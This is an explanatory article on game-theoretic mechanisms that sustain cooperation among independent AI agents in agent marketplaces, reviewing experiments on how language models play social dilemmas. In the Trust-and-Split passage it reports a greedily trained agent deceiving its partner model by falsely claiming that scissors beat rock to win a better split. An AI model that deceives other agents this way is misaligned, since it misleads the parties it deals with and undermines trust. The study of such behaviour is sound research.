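# Mechanisms that sustain cooperation among independent AI agents without changing their objectives

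## Why do self-interested agents miss outcomes they would all prefer?

A cooperation mechanism changes how agents interact so that an outcome they all prefer becomes stable, without changing the agents' preferences. Repeated dealings, reputation records, mediators, contracts and fines can all serve this purpose, and people relied on them long before software agents existed. These mechanisms matter for artificial intelligence because large language models now work as agents, making decisions and taking actions for a user, and they interact with agents working for someone else. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the tools for studying these interactions.

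PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was opening a marketplace where AI agents hire and pay each other autonomously (*OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*). In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, already expected a vast economy of agents to emerge without anyone planning it. Little would separate it from the human economy, and its trades would be too numerous and too fast for people to oversee directly. The designer of such a marketplace sets the rules of trade but, as Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, may have little control over the agents' goals.

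Suppose two agents on such a marketplace agree to swap services. Agent A works for a travel company and will translate documents for Agent B. Agent B works for a law firm and will check contracts for Agent A. Each can do the job carefully or hand over hasty work that looks fine on delivery. They deliver at the same time and will never meet again. If both do hasty work, each gets 1 point. An agent that works carefully loses 1 point to extra computing and gives its partner 2 more points.

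### One trade, four outcomes

If careful work is cooperation and hasty work is defection, the swap is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The payoffs below, with A's first in each cell, match those in the version that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave to language models.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
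| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, here A and B. An *action* is an option open to a player. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. If A minded leaving B with a bad contract review, the 3 in the table would be wrong.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns A 1 more point either way, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. An action *strictly dominates* another if it earns the player more points against every choice the other players could make. It *weakly dominates* if it never earns fewer points and earns more against at least one of those choices. A *dominant action* is one that dominates all of a player's alternatives. Defection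 is dominant for A and, since the table is symmetric, for B too.

A earns more by defecting even when it is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability p, A earns an average of 2p by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, by defecting, so defecting earns 1 point more whatever p is. If A cooperates with probability q, it earns q points less on average than if it always defected.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be a single action or a lottery over actions. Formally, uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ is its strategy, and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The outcomes in which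 only one agent cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches to cooperation on its own drops from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in the game.

A *Pareto improvement* on an outcome, in the strict sense used here, is another outcome that every player prefers. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection because it raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 2. The outcome where only A defects is not, because A's payoff would rise from 1 to 3 while B's fell from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is the only outcome that both agents would agree to leave, yet it is where two self-interested agents end up. A *mixed-motive game* is one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such a game is a *social dilemma* if self-interested play leaves everyone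 worse off than joint cooperation would.

A weakness of Nash equilibrium is that, in interactions with more than one step, it lets players rely on threats they would never carry out. Suppose that after delivery each agent can inspect the other's work and file a complaint, which takes half a point from the complainant and 2 points from the target. Both agents plan to cooperate, and to complain if the partner defects. Under these plans each earns 2 points. An agent that defects earns 3 but loses 2 to the complaint, ending with 1, so neither gains by switching and the plans form a Nash equilibrium. After a defection, however, the wronged agent has 0 points, and complaining would lower its score to minus one half with no gain. A self-interested agent would therefore not complain, and its partner defects because it can predict this.

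A *subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes plans of this sort. It is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies still form a Nash equilibrium from every later decision point, including those that play never reaches. The one-shot trade has only one decision point, so every Nash equilibrium in it is also subgame perfect. Adding a second round or a penalty makes the distinction important, because cooperation then depends on what agents would do after a defection.

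### Three more dilemmas

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small and symmetric. Tewolde and colleagues use three further dilemmas, each of which drops one of its simplifications.

The *Public Goods Game* adds a third player. Each player starts with 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it evenly among all three, whether or not they contributed. If k players contribute, each contributor ends with 1.5k/3, and each player who kept the point ends with 1 + 1.5k/3.

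| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Suppose three players each have one point, and any points they contribute are multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among them. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so each does better by keeping their point, whatever the others do. If all three keep their points, each ends with 1, but if all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributing increases the group's total, but less than the number of players, so that contributors get back less than they put in. An open-source coding project is a typical example.

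With three players, two who agree to contribute may gain nothing if the third doesn't join them. If the third keeps its point, the two contributors get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, and the free-rider gets 2. A contributor that retaliates by keeping its point next time also hurts the other contributor, whereas retaliation in a two-player game hurts only the agent that provoked it.

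In the *Traveler's Dilemma* the players have to reason in several steps. Kaushik Basu, the economist who devised it in 1994, tells the original story in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*: an airline has damaged two travellers' identical antiques, and a manager asks each of them separately to name a price. In the version for software agents, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the seller with the higher price earns the lower price minus 2. The game is symmetric, so a table of one seller's earnings describes it fully:

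| Own price | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 | Rival at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The sellers would like to both charge 5, but no single price is dominant, because the best reply to 5 is 4 and the best reply to 4 is 3. The argument for low prices therefore has to rule out prices in stages. A price of 4 weakly dominates 5, since it does equally well against 2 and 3 and better against 4 and 5. A seller who reasons this way drops 5 and expects the rival to drop it too. Once 5 is ruled out, 3 weakly dominates 4, and once 4 is also ruled out, 2 beats 3. Both sellers end up charging 2, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

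In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rational agent defects whether or not it thinks its partner is rational. To arrive at 2 in the Traveler's Dilemma, a seller must be rational, believe its rival is rational, and believe its rival believes the same of it. Basu doubts that this chain of beliefs holds. He accepts that the low price is clearly right if the only prices are 2 and 3, since the game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. But when prices go up to 100, he expects even ruthless and clever players to choose high numbers. Each would ignore the argument for undercutting by a dollar, expecting the other to ignore it too, and both would do well. He admits that nobody has managed to turn this into a theory, because the same argument eliminates the highest number on any definite list of "high numbers a ruthless player might choose", then the next highest, and so on. I think his doubt is a reason to trust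 the equilibrium prediction less in the Traveler's Dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives no reason to think that 5 and 5 is stable, since either seller can still get 6 by naming 4.

The *Trust Game* is asymmetric. An investor has already entrusted 1 point to a business and decides whether to add another 4. The business multiplies whatever it holds by 4, and its owner decides whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them. In the simultaneous version the owner chooses without seeing how much the investor put in. The investor's payoff comes first:

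| | Owner shares | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor adds 4** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping is the owner's dominant action, because it earns 20 rather than 10 if the investor invests and 4 rather than 2 if the investor holds back. The investor has no dominant action. It does better to invest if the owner will share (10 against 6) and to hold back if the owner will keep the proceeds (4 against 0). Expecting the owner to keep them, the investor holds back, and each gets 4 when both could have had 10. Only the owner would gain by deviating from that better outcome, so a mechanism that made sharing worth the owner's while would be enough. A self-interested investor who expected the owner to share would invest without further incentive.

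### When cooperation is already stable

Some failures to cooperate have a different cause. In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Changing a single number in the running example, the lone defector's payoff, from 3 to 1 gives a simple version:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
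| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 1 instead of 2, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 1, so that is also an equilibrium. Neither hunter has a reason to betray the other, but hunting stag is the better choice only when the partner does the same, and A may not be sure that B will. This is a *coordination problem*, in which a good equilibrium exists but the players have to settle on it together.

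How sure A must be that B will cooperate depends on what A could get by defecting. Let p be the probability A assigns to B cooperating, and t the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, with the other payoffs kept at 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns tp + (1 − p), so for t below 2, cooperating is better when p is greater than 1/(3 − t). With t = 1, as in the table, A should hunt stag if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. With t = 1.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure. At t = 2, the two actions are equal even if A is certain that B will cooperate, and above 2, defecting is better however confident A is. Reassuring A about B can therefore lead it to cooperate in a Stag Hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma such as the running example, where t = 3.

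The distinction still matters after someone adds a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium of their dilemmas even with repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts in place. The mechanism adds a cooperative equilibrium, so agents that faced a social dilemma now face something closer to a Stag Hunt, where they can still all defect.

### Why better reasoning is not enough

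Two sufficiently intelligent agents can see that they are both heading for 1 point when they could each get 2. This gives neither a reason to act differently, because neither can choose between those outcomes alone. A controls only its own row. Within each column, it chooses between 2 and 3 points or between 0 and 1, and more careful reasoning makes it less likely to get those comparisons wrong. Tewolde similarly holds that free-riding and exploitation in agent marketplaces are not merely the result of poor reasoning.

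Adding communication doesn't help, for the same reason. A and B can promise each other careful work before they deliver, but if the promises aren't binding, each still gains a point by breaking its own. Promises can help in a Stag Hunt, because a hunter that expects its partner to believe its promise does best by keeping it. Letting one agent commit first, in public, doesn't solve the dilemma either. If A irrevocably commits to careful work, B's best reply is hasty work, which earns it 3 points. An outside adviser who privately recommends cooperation to both agents also fails, since each does better by ignoring the advice.

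An agent may be able to escape this problem if it believes its partner reasons just as it does. If B's choice must match A's, the outcomes where only one cooperates are impossible, and A is choosing between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A needs grounds for that belief, such as access to B's code or good evidence that the two agents are alike, and being able to reason carefully doesn't provide them.

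The dilemma would also disappear if the agents cared enough about each other's points. Careful work takes 1 point from the agent that does it and gives its partner 2, so an agent that valued each of its partner's points at more than half of one of its own would cooperate regardless of what it expected in return. But developers would have to build that concern into every agent on the marketplace, and the company running the marketplace usually builds none of them.

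## Why change the interaction rather than the agents' objectives?

Developers can give an agent some of that concern for its partner by asking for it in the prompt or by training the model. If every developer did so, a marketplace would hardly need new rules. Experiments show that both methods change behaviour, but also that an agent changed this way can do badly when its partner's developer hasn't done the same.

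### Prompts and training

The easiest way to change an agent's objectives is to add a sentence at the top of its prompt. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 personas such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader, and had it play six rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Altruistic personas cooperated in 67% of rounds and cooperative ones in 62%, compared with 56% for a control group with neutral or blank prompts, 41% for selfish personas and 34% for competitive ones. Even the altruistic personas cooperated only 11 percentage points more than the control group, and results varied widely within each group. Personas made a larger relative difference in a one-shot game where one player alone decides how to share a sum. In that game, the altruistic group averaged 0.44 on a cooperation scale from 0 to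 1, the control group 0.18 and the competitive group 0.03.

Training alters the model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding it for acting morally. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

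*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a version that uses worked examples instead of rewards. It calculates the best choices for an agent with given preferences, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them. One set of preferences is purely self-interested, and the other comes from an economic model called *homo moralis*, an agent that partly considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In the basic form of that model, the agent puts weight κ on the payoff it would get if its partner copied its action, and weight 1 − κ on the payoff it actually expects. In the running example, if the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p(1 − κ) + 2κ and defecting is worth (1 + 2p)(1 − κ) + κ. The difference is 2κ − 1, so the agent cooperates whenever κ is above one half. This difference doesn't depend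 on p, so such an agent cooperates even with a partner it is certain will defect.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train agents that cooperate without being so easy to exploit. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever choices earned the most reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each played repeated two-player dilemmas against copies of themselves, and all of them ended up playing greedily. The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out for a player than that player could expect on average. Ordinary training strengthens agent 1's action in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

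A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

Here A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, β is the weight on the new term, and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. Training strengthens actions that help the partner when recent rounds have gone well for agent 1 (a positive sum), and actions that hurt the partner when they have gone badly (a negative sum). The agents learned to reciprocate both kind and greedy behavior.

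### What cooperative agents lose to selfish ones

As Tewolde argues, we cannot assume that all participants in an open ecosystem get the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to give up payoff will survive stronger optimisation. For example, the travel company may tell Agent A to work carefully for the good of both sides while the law firm tells Agent B to keep its costs down. A then earns 0 and B earns 3, so the travel company has a good reason to delete its instruction.

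GPT-3.5 with an altruistic persona was open to this kind of loss. With this persona, the most recent version that Phelps and Russell tested cooperated at least three-quarters of the time whether or not its partner did. At their payoffs, an agent that cooperates in three-quarters of rounds with a constant defector averages $0.75 a round, while its partner averages $6. The agent would have averaged $3 by always defecting. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also cites earlier work in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could leave models more open to exploitation by self-interested agents.

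Piche and colleagues measured the loss in a game they call Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1, so the roles vary from round to round. The agents exchange messages about their hands, and then each claims some coins. Each agent averages 50 points a round if the one who values the coins more always takes them all, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything, because they then split the coins.

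Agents rewarded for the two players' combined points averaged 49.9 with one another. Paired with greedy agents, which were trained only for their own points, they averaged 17.5 while their partners averaged 50.6. They would have done better by being greedy themselves. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation, averaging 41.6 with one another, but lost much less to greedy partners, averaging 26.2 to the partners' 30.0.

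A greedily trained agent can also learn to exploit a model that nobody deliberately made generous. When the researchers trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running at low reasoning effort, it started to exploit that model after about 50 training steps. It claimed, for example, that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the resulting split. An agent trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because greedy play did not earn it more.

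That is the best evidence for the training approach, though it comes from a narrow set of tests, all of them two-player games. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play. All the successful runs used models from one family, Qwen-2.5. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

Even if no individual agent ever changes its behaviour, competition can remove the generous ones. Suppose a fraction x of the agents on a marketplace always cooperate, the rest always defect, and the platform pairs them at random for one round of the running example. Cooperators earn 2x on average and defectors earn 1 + 2x, so the average over everyone is 1 + x. *Replicator dynamics* is a model of selection in which strategies that earn more become more common. It sets the growth of a group's share equal to that share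 times the group's lead over the average:

dx/dt = x[2x − (1 + x)] = −x(1 − x)

This is negative for every mix of the two types, so the share of cooperators shrinks towards zero and the average payoff falls towards 1. Users can cause this just by switching to whichever agent earns more. Tewolde and colleagues applied such a model to six language models, and without a mechanism it drove out GPT-4o, the only one of the six that still cooperated fairly often.

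### Models that reason more and cooperate less

Ordinary training teaches chatbots to be helpful and fair, but they may cooperate less when they reason before acting. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They first put GPT-4o in a one-shot Public Goods Game with four players. Each player had 100 points to keep or contribute, and the organiser doubled all contributions and split them evenly, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

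The researchers then compared models from four companies with their reasoning counterparts. Their Prisoner's Dilemma uses the running example's payoffs multiplied by 100. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Model, and its reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's Dilemma, without → with reasoning | Public Goods Game, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
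| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell with explicit reasoning in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek V3 already defected almost every time without explicit reasoning. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine how a model will behave, and its developer's other choices also matter. Defection is the dominant action in both games, so the models that defected were not making a mistake.

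In a last experiment, groups of four with different mixes of GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the Public Goods Game. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points and shared in GPT-4o's contributions. But average earnings fell as groups included more o1 players, from 3,932 points in all-GPT-4o groups to 740 in all-o1 groups. A user who compared the two models within a mixed group would pick o1, but if every user in a marketplace did that, the results would resemble those of the all-o1 groups, which earned the least. However, the prompts did not state that the game would repeat, so the result doesn't show how o1 would play if it knew it would meet the same partners again.

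Li and Shirado conclude that developers should build social intelligence into models alongside reasoning, which is a case for better training. Later results make it harder to rely on a model's default behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models also free-ride in repeated public goods games. Part of the difference between the first two studies probably comes from the instructions. Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and had most of them, including GPT-4o, reason first. Under those conditions GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, down from 95%. This is a concern for marketplaces because a company that deploys an agent is likely to tell it to look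 after the company's interests.

### What counts as a cooperation mechanism

In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde asks how to redesign an interaction so that rational agents can cooperate whatever their goals. Tewolde's answer is a cooperation mechanism, which may change whom an agent deals with, what it knows about them, or which agreements it can enter.

The individual mechanisms are much older than the term *cooperation mechanism*. In 1960, Ronald Coase wrote about payments that offset harm, and around 1980 Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues cite *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, for a theoretical treatment of repetition and other mechanisms, and add an experimental comparison. They distinguish their use of "mechanism" from its use in *mechanism design*, the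 branch of game theory in which a designer often creates a game from scratch. A cooperation mechanism instead modifies a *base game*, the one-shot game that the agents already face.

Tewolde and colleagues impose two conditions on these modifications. Players must remain free to act as they would in the base game, and the mechanism must not add payoff to the system. A platform would break the first condition if it inspected every delivery and blocked hasty work, and the second if it used its own funds to pay agents a bonus for careful work. In the running example, any bonus above 1 point makes cooperation dominant, so the platform would pay the two agents more than 2 points per swap to raise their joint payoff from 2 to 4. Without the two conditions, the problem would be trivial because any designer with enough power or money could produce cooperation.

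A mechanism must also make the better outcome an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues set a demanding standard for this. Whenever every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the game with the mechanism must have a subgame perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs as that combination. They prove that mediation and contracts meet this standard, and that repetition and a detailed reputation record also meet it when the chance of another round is high enough.

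### Three arrangements that fall short

Messages, public commitments and private advice all satisfy the two conditions, but none of them makes cooperation stable, as the swap between A and B showed.

*Cheap talk*, or non-binding communication, does not change the 1-point gain from defecting. The messages also carry little information. A gets 2 extra points if B cooperates, whatever A does, so A would promise careful work even if it planned to defect.

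A public commitment by one player does no better, even if that player commits to a probability of cooperating. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate with probability q, and B sees this before choosing. B earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the value of q. A then earns 1 − q, so it does best by committing to defect (q = 0). A commitment would help if it depended on B's behaviour. If A could bind itself to cooperate only when B does, B would earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

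The third arrangement is an adviser who picks one of the four outcomes at random, with probabilities both agents know, and tells each agent only its own action. This can help when an agent's best action depends on what the other does. Drivers at a crossing obey a traffic light because each wants to go only when the other stops. In the running example, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both would ignore advice to cooperate and follow only advice to defect.

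In all three cases, B's choice doesn't respond to A's and neither agent's payoffs change, so defecting always earns A 1 more point. A mechanism has to change one of these conditions, either by letting B respond to what A does or by attaching a payment to A's action.

### Does a contract rewrite an agent's objectives?

A critic could object that the payment option seems to change the agents' objectives, because a contract changes the numbers in the payoff table and those numbers describe what the agents want.

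Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects on a cooperator must give its partner 2 points. The defector now ends with 1 point instead of 3, and its partner ends with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating earns each agent 2 points whatever the other does, while defecting earns 1, so both cooperate. A still prefers 3 points to 2, but defecting on a cooperator no longer earns it 3. If the contract lapses, A goes back to defecting. An agent trained to value its partner's points would keep cooperating without a contract, because training changed how it ranks the outcomes.

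The objection identifies a real limit of such contracts, which assume that the agents have something they can transfer and that the recipient values it. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone else. They also describe contracts as unusually powerful, because payments can divide payoffs in ways that no combination of actions in the base game could. Repetition, reputation and mediation do not need such transfers, so the objection does not apply to them.

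### Do mechanisms still need goodwill?

A second objection is that universal defection remains an equilibrium even with a mechanism in place, so perhaps only well-meaning agents will choose the better one.

Moving to the better equilibrium often requires confidence in the partner, which a selfish agent can also have. The contract above requires very little. Suppose it binds only if both agents sign, and otherwise they defect as before. If B refuses, A gets 1 point whether or not it signs. If B signs, A gets 2 points by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing weakly dominates refusing, so a selfish agent has no reason to refuse even if it doubts its partner. Repeated play requires more confidence, because an agent that cooperates in the first round loses a point if its partner always defects.

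The reasons language models give are consistent with this. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read other models' written reasoning and mark which of 15 justifications appeared in it. Under the mechanisms, the most common partial justifications for cooperating were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. Models can therefore describe cooperation as the selfish choice once a mechanism is in place, although the prompts had asked for selfish play and written reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice.

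Goodwill matters more when agents have to give up something of their own to enforce the rules. Li and Shirado also showed models a player who had taken points from someone else, and let them give up 6 points to take 30 away from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 59. DeepSeek R1 punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart, so reasoning doesn't always reduce punishment. But a self-interested agent won't punish for nothing in return, so the designer of a mechanism that relies on bystanders has to reward them for punishing or have the platform do it.

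### Where the two approaches help each other

Advantage Alignment combines the two. Its extra term adds up the agent's results from earlier rounds. A one-round game has no earlier rounds, so the term is zero and the method reduces to the ordinary training that produces greedy agents. The trained agents can cooperate without losing out because the game repeats, and training teaches them how to use that repetition. Piche and colleagues also tried prompting an untrained model to reciprocate. This produced the right pattern in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not robust cooperation in their two more complex games, which suggests that a mechanism can be in place and still fail to sustain cooperation if the agents lack the skill to use it.

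Cooperative habits can also help a population start cooperating. When an agent begins by cooperating, partners that reciprocate can cooperate in return, and if the agent stops when a partner exploits it, it loses little. The mechanism in turn reduces the losses that would otherwise push companies to remove these habits from their agents.

Sometimes no mechanism is available. If two agents meet only once, with no record of what they did and nobody to enforce an agreement, only their dispositions can keep them from defecting. Dispositions also matter to people outside the deal. A mechanism helps the agents reach an outcome they all prefer, and if that outcome harms someone else, a purely self-interested agent has no reason to refuse it.

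## How can a record of past behaviour sustain cooperation?

A and B defect in a single swap because nothing later depends on what they do. If they expect to trade again, B can base its next delivery on how A behaved in this swap. Game theorists call this *direct reciprocity*. If A will instead trade with other agents who can look up how it treated B, those agents can respond in B's place. This is *indirect reciprocity*. In both cases A still cares only about its own points, but defecting now reduces the points it earns later.

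### Retaliation between regular partners

Suppose that after every swap A and B trade again with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. Both follow a strategy called *grim trigger*: they cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect for good. An agent that keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 points once and 1 point in each later round, since its partner defects from then on and its own best reply is to defect as well. It expects

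3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sums by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If A defects today, it gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in each later swap. At δ = 1/2, A expects one more swap on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. The threat is also credible because neither agent gains by stopping once both are defecting. The two strategies therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

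Agents that see only their last few rounds can still sustain cooperation, because retaliation doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each agent remembers three rounds. It defects if exactly one of the two agents defected in any of those rounds, and otherwise cooperates. If A defects, both agents defect for the next three rounds, then A's defection drops out of memory and cooperation resumes. A gains 1 point from defecting, then loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds if they take place. The expected loss is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 1.952, so A is worse off for defecting. Ending the punishment early also leaves an agent worse off, because it gets 0 instead of 1 for cooperating alone and sets off three more rounds of defection.

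Under this rule δ must be at least about 0.54, only slightly higher than under permanent retaliation. A one-round punishment would be too weak at any δ, because A would gain 1 point and lose only δ. Very long punishments are risky because agents make mistakes. If each delivery has a 1% chance of turning out badly by accident, two agents playing grim trigger have only about a 37% chance of still cooperating after 50 rounds. Agents using the three-round rule would return to cooperating after each accident.

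### A known last round

These sums assume that A and B never know which swap will be their last. If they know they will trade exactly ten times, the tenth swap is a one-shot game and both defect in it. Nothing A does in the ninth swap can then affect the tenth, so both defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier swap. With a continuation probability, any swap may be followed by another, so there is no known last swap from which to reason backwards.

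The full unravelling requires each agent to rely on the other's rationality and on the other's beliefs about its own rationality, much as in the Traveler's Dilemma. The first step does not require this, because defecting in the tenth round earns A 1 more point whatever A believes about B.

### The folk theorem

Careful work in every round is only one of many patterns that repetition can support. The general result is the *folk theorem*, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved for subgame perfect equilibria in 1986. It starts from the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who replies as well as it can. In the running example this is 1, because an agent can always defect. Now take any average payoffs that some mix of the game's outcomes would produce and that give each player more than this minimum. If δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium with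 those averages. (With three or more players the theorem needs a further technical condition.)

This generality also allows bad equilibria. Suppose A always cooperates, while B defects in two of every five rounds. A averages 1.2 points per round and B averages 2.4. If A ever defects, B defects in every later round and A gets 1 point per round. A therefore keeps cooperating if it is patient enough, although the two agents together earn less than if both always cooperated. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that the agents settle on it.

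Axelrod's 1980 tournament suggested which habits help agents sustain cooperation. The winning strategy, *tit for tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous action. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) describes the strategies that do best against a wide range of partners as nice (never the first to defect), forgiving and retaliatory.

Tit for tat is nevertheless a weaker solution than its record suggests, because its threat to retaliate isn't always credible. In the running example, an agent can't gain by defecting against tit for tat once δ reaches 1/2. But if A defects once and both agents then follow tit for tat, they take turns exploiting each other from then on. At δ = 0.8, B would expect 3/(1 − 0.8²), or about 8.3 points, from retaliating, and 10 from ignoring the defection.

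### What language models do when the game repeats

Most experiments record how a model plays against particular partners. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This gave them a whole strategy for each model, which they could check against the theory. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one player defected. Here too, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2.

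All five models were willing to cooperate, and four always did so in the first round. GPT-4o then played grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only in the round after its partner had exploited it. A partner that always defects against Claude alternates between 5 points and 1, which averages to the 3 points per round it would get from cooperating. Because the 5 comes first, Claude's strategy was an equilibrium only if the game was certain never to end. At δ = 0.99, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were equilibria.

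The researchers then told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, equivalent to values of δ between 0.99 and 0.5. Claude and Llama did not adjust their strategies. Llama always answered with grim trigger, which was an equilibrium at every value tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 correctly became less cooperative as the game became more likely to end, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy.

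A known ending had less effect than theory predicts. When the models knew they would play one another for exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, after cooperating in the first nine. The others passed up a gain that carried no risk of retaliation. Adding one sentence that told the models to maximise their own points had a much larger effect. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always, although the game still repeated and cooperation could have earned them more. However, the prompt also demanded a one-letter answer with no explanation, so the results may understate what the models would do after reasoning in writing.

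Cooperation based on past behaviour can also fail when agents don't forgive. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games with each other and with simple scripted partners. When one scripted partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the partner cooperated in the other nine. Because the partner didn't retaliate, GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. With a partner as unforgiving as itself, one accidental defection would have ended cooperation for the rest of the game. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

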